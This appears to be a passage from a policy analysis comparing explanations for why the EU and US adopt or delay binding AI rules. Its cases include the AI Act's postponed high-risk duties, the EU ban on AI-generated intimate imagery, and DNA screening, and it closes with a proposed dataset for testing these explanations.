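| Duty | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Marking output, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
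| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

At first sight, the delays support the cost explanation, because the expensive high-risk duties were delayed for longer than marking, which is cheap. A provider of a high-risk system needs risk management, documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment of compliance.

The European Commission gave different reasons for the delays when it proposed them in November 2025. The technical standards that companies would use to comply with the high-risk duties were late, and several member states had not appointed the authorities to enforce those duties. For marking, the Commission proposed a six-month grace period to give existing providers time to adapt, and legislators cut it to four months.

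Missing standards are a sign that a countermeasure is immature, so the long delays are better evidence for the effect of maturity than for the effect of cost. But marking AI-generated content had no recognised benchmarks either, and the EU went ahead with that requirement, using a voluntary code to support it. Cost may explain why the EU didn't also go ahead with the rules for high-risk systems, since the Commission presented the amendments delaying them as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on business. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the late standards gave legislators a publicly defensible reason to grant it.

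The top row of the table is the main difficulty for the cost explanation. Misalignment is harder to measure than bias in a hiring tool, yet the EU didn't postpone the duties on new frontier models. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a much longer grace period than the one for marking. This slightly supports the cost explanation, but the longer period matters less each year because developers replace their leading models so often.

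### The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The same amendments added a ban that the Commission's proposal hadn't contained. According to William Fry, since 2 December 2026 nobody may market an AI system in the EU that is intended to produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A general-purpose image tool also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring for abuse. William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone.

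The maximum fine is EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 700 million, compared with up to EUR 300 million for breaking the labelling rules. The measure counts as "prohibition" on the six-level scale, although the test for general-purpose tools resembles a performance standard without a number.

Visible victims explain the timing well. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children and posted them publicly. Legislators then added the ban to a package that mainly postponed duties. They agreed on the amendments in May, and the ban applied less than a year after the scandal. Output filters hadn't suddenly become cheaper in those months, so a change in cost can't explain why the ban appeared when it did.

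Low cost may still have made the ban possible. Companies that run image tools on their own servers already had filters, so legislators could require filters without taking a useful product off the market. This fits the earlier inequality, in which public alarm and low cost together make regulation more likely. The Hugging Face intrusion also caused alarm, but its victims were companies, its remedy was expensive, and Congress had passed no law in response five months later. The two incidents differ in jurisdiction as well as in cost and victims, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

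The ban will be harder to apply to open-weight image tools, whose users can remove the safeguards. A provider might argue that removing them is a "significant technical modification", which would take the misuse outside the ban. If regulators agreed, the ban would be strictest for hosted tools, where safeguards cost little, and would have little effect on open-weight ones. The cost explanation would then predict which tools the ban affects better than it predicts the ban's timing.

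### Industry support, China and existing law

Industry support is closely related to cost but not the same as it. The industry letter in favour of open weights had wide support, and the United States has no federal restriction on them. Many AI companies signed the EU's labelling code. Gene synthesis is the exception, because large DNA suppliers and the heads of leading AI companies want compulsory screening but Congress has not required it.

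If rivalry with China explains which rules get adopted, rules should be weak where they would slow American developers and strict where they would slow Chinese companies. American policy on open weights fits the first prediction, and the November rule on remote access to chips fits the second. The stalled cloud-identity rule doesn't fit, since it would have applied only to foreign customers. Rivalry also doesn't stop governments from adopting cheap rules, such as China's labelling law. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for self-regulation of general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers, but the EU adopted binding duties.

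Legislators can model new rules on existing laws. The AI Act's duties on models with "systemic risk" resemble those the EU had already imposed on very large online platforms, which must assess systemic risks, reduce them and submit to audits. This helps explain how the EU could regulate misalignment without a technical fix. Bank rules provide a similar model for customer verification, as ingredient lists do for labelling. In the United States, however, existing law makes open weights harder to regulate, because export controls generally exempt published technology and free-speech law may protect publication.

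Hung and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that officials write more, and in more detail, about risks that match an established regulatory category, such as privacy and security. In their counts, security comes up in 332 documents and privacy in 184, both far more than misalignment, but the share of those documents with concrete measures is no higher. A familiar category therefore seems to make officials more likely to mention a risk, but not to write about it more specifically.

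Existing law can also make a new AI law unnecessary. The experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents in any broad risk area mention the sector. Banks must already follow detailed general rules, and the archive excludes most of them.

TechTarget offers a narrower version, in which governments act first on risks that fit a national-security framework. Its example is the US programme for early government access to new models, which followed alarm about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The programme shows how fast officials can respond to a security scare, but it was voluntary, so it is weak evidence about binding rules.

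### Scoring the explanations

In the next table, a plus means a factor favours a binding rule, a minus means it works against one, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or the factor matters little. The scores are rough judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Risk | Cost | Visible victims | Industry support | Rivalry with China | Existing law to copy | Binding rule in the EU? | Binding US federal rule? |
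|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | + | + | + | 0 | + | Yes | No |
| Anonymous customers | + | − | + | 0 | + | No | Partly |
| Misalignment | − | − until July 2026, 0 since | 0 | − | 0 | Yes | No |
| Open-weight misuse | − | − | − | − | − | Yes, mainly for the most capable models | No |

Cost correctly predicts one of the four EU outcomes. In the United States it predicts two, or three if a condition on federal funding counts as a binding rule. Whether a risk has visible victims correctly predicts two of the four EU outcomes, but a difference of one case is too small to choose between the explanations.

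Labelling has pluses in almost every column and open weights have only minuses, so these two risks can't distinguish between the explanations. A law on labelling equally supports the explanations based on cost, victims, industry support and existing law. With five explanations and only four risks, some weighting of the columns could also fit almost any outcome. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful.

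| Case | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| No US law requires every DNA supplier to screen | Visible victims | Cost, industry support, existing law to copy |
| EU duties on frontier models | Existing law to copy | Cost, visible victims |
| SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed | Cost of the duty, industry support | Visible victims |
| The EU banned AI-generated intimate imagery after the Grok scandal | Visible victims | A fall in cost as the trigger |
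| The 2023 order regulated frontier models more strictly than labelling | Existing legal powers | Cost |

The DNA case is probably the most informative of the five. Screening is affordable, the industry wants it and banks offer a model, but nobody has carried out a known attack with mail-order DNA. This suggests that the lack of victims is an obstacle. A sceptic can reply that Congress has passed hardly any AI safety laws, so the case may reflect general gridlock rather than anything particular to DNA. The EU's screening proposal will help to settle the question. If it becomes law before any such attack, visible victims matter less than the American record suggests.

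### A dataset that could separate them

A proper test needs proposals that failed as well as laws that passed. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) points to an analysis of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Those laws would show which kinds of rule are enacted most often, but without the failed bills nobody can tell whether cheap rules pass more easily or legislators propose more of them. The dataset should also include countermeasures that no legislator proposed, since a high cost may deter legislators from drafting a bill.

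Each row of the dataset could describe one countermeasure in one jurisdiction in one year, such as "DNA screening, Maryland, 2021". Researchers would record whether a binding rule took effect and at what level of obligation. They would also record the burden on firms, the cost per dollar of harm avoided, the maturity of the countermeasure, recent incidents, lobbying on each side, laws that could serve as a template and the number of bodies that had to agree. A statistical model could then estimate how each factor changes the chance of a rule in the following year.

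The number of countermeasures in the dataset matters more than the number of rows. Ten countermeasures in 50 states over five years would give 2,500 rows but little more than ten independent cases for judging the effect of cost, because a watermark, for example, costs about the same in Ohio as in Texas. Researchers would do better to collect several dozen countermeasures, including ones from outside AI, and to look for sudden changes in cost. Anthropic's misuse classifiers are a candidate, because the computing cost of running them fell sharply within about a year. If cost matters, legislators' support for requiring such classifiers should grow more after that drop than their support for requiring safeguards whose cost stayed the same.

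Some of the federal laws that Hung and colleagues examined took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days, so researchers should follow a bill for at least two years before they count it as a failure. They should also use cost estimates made before the vote and ask engineers who don't know the outcome to rate them.
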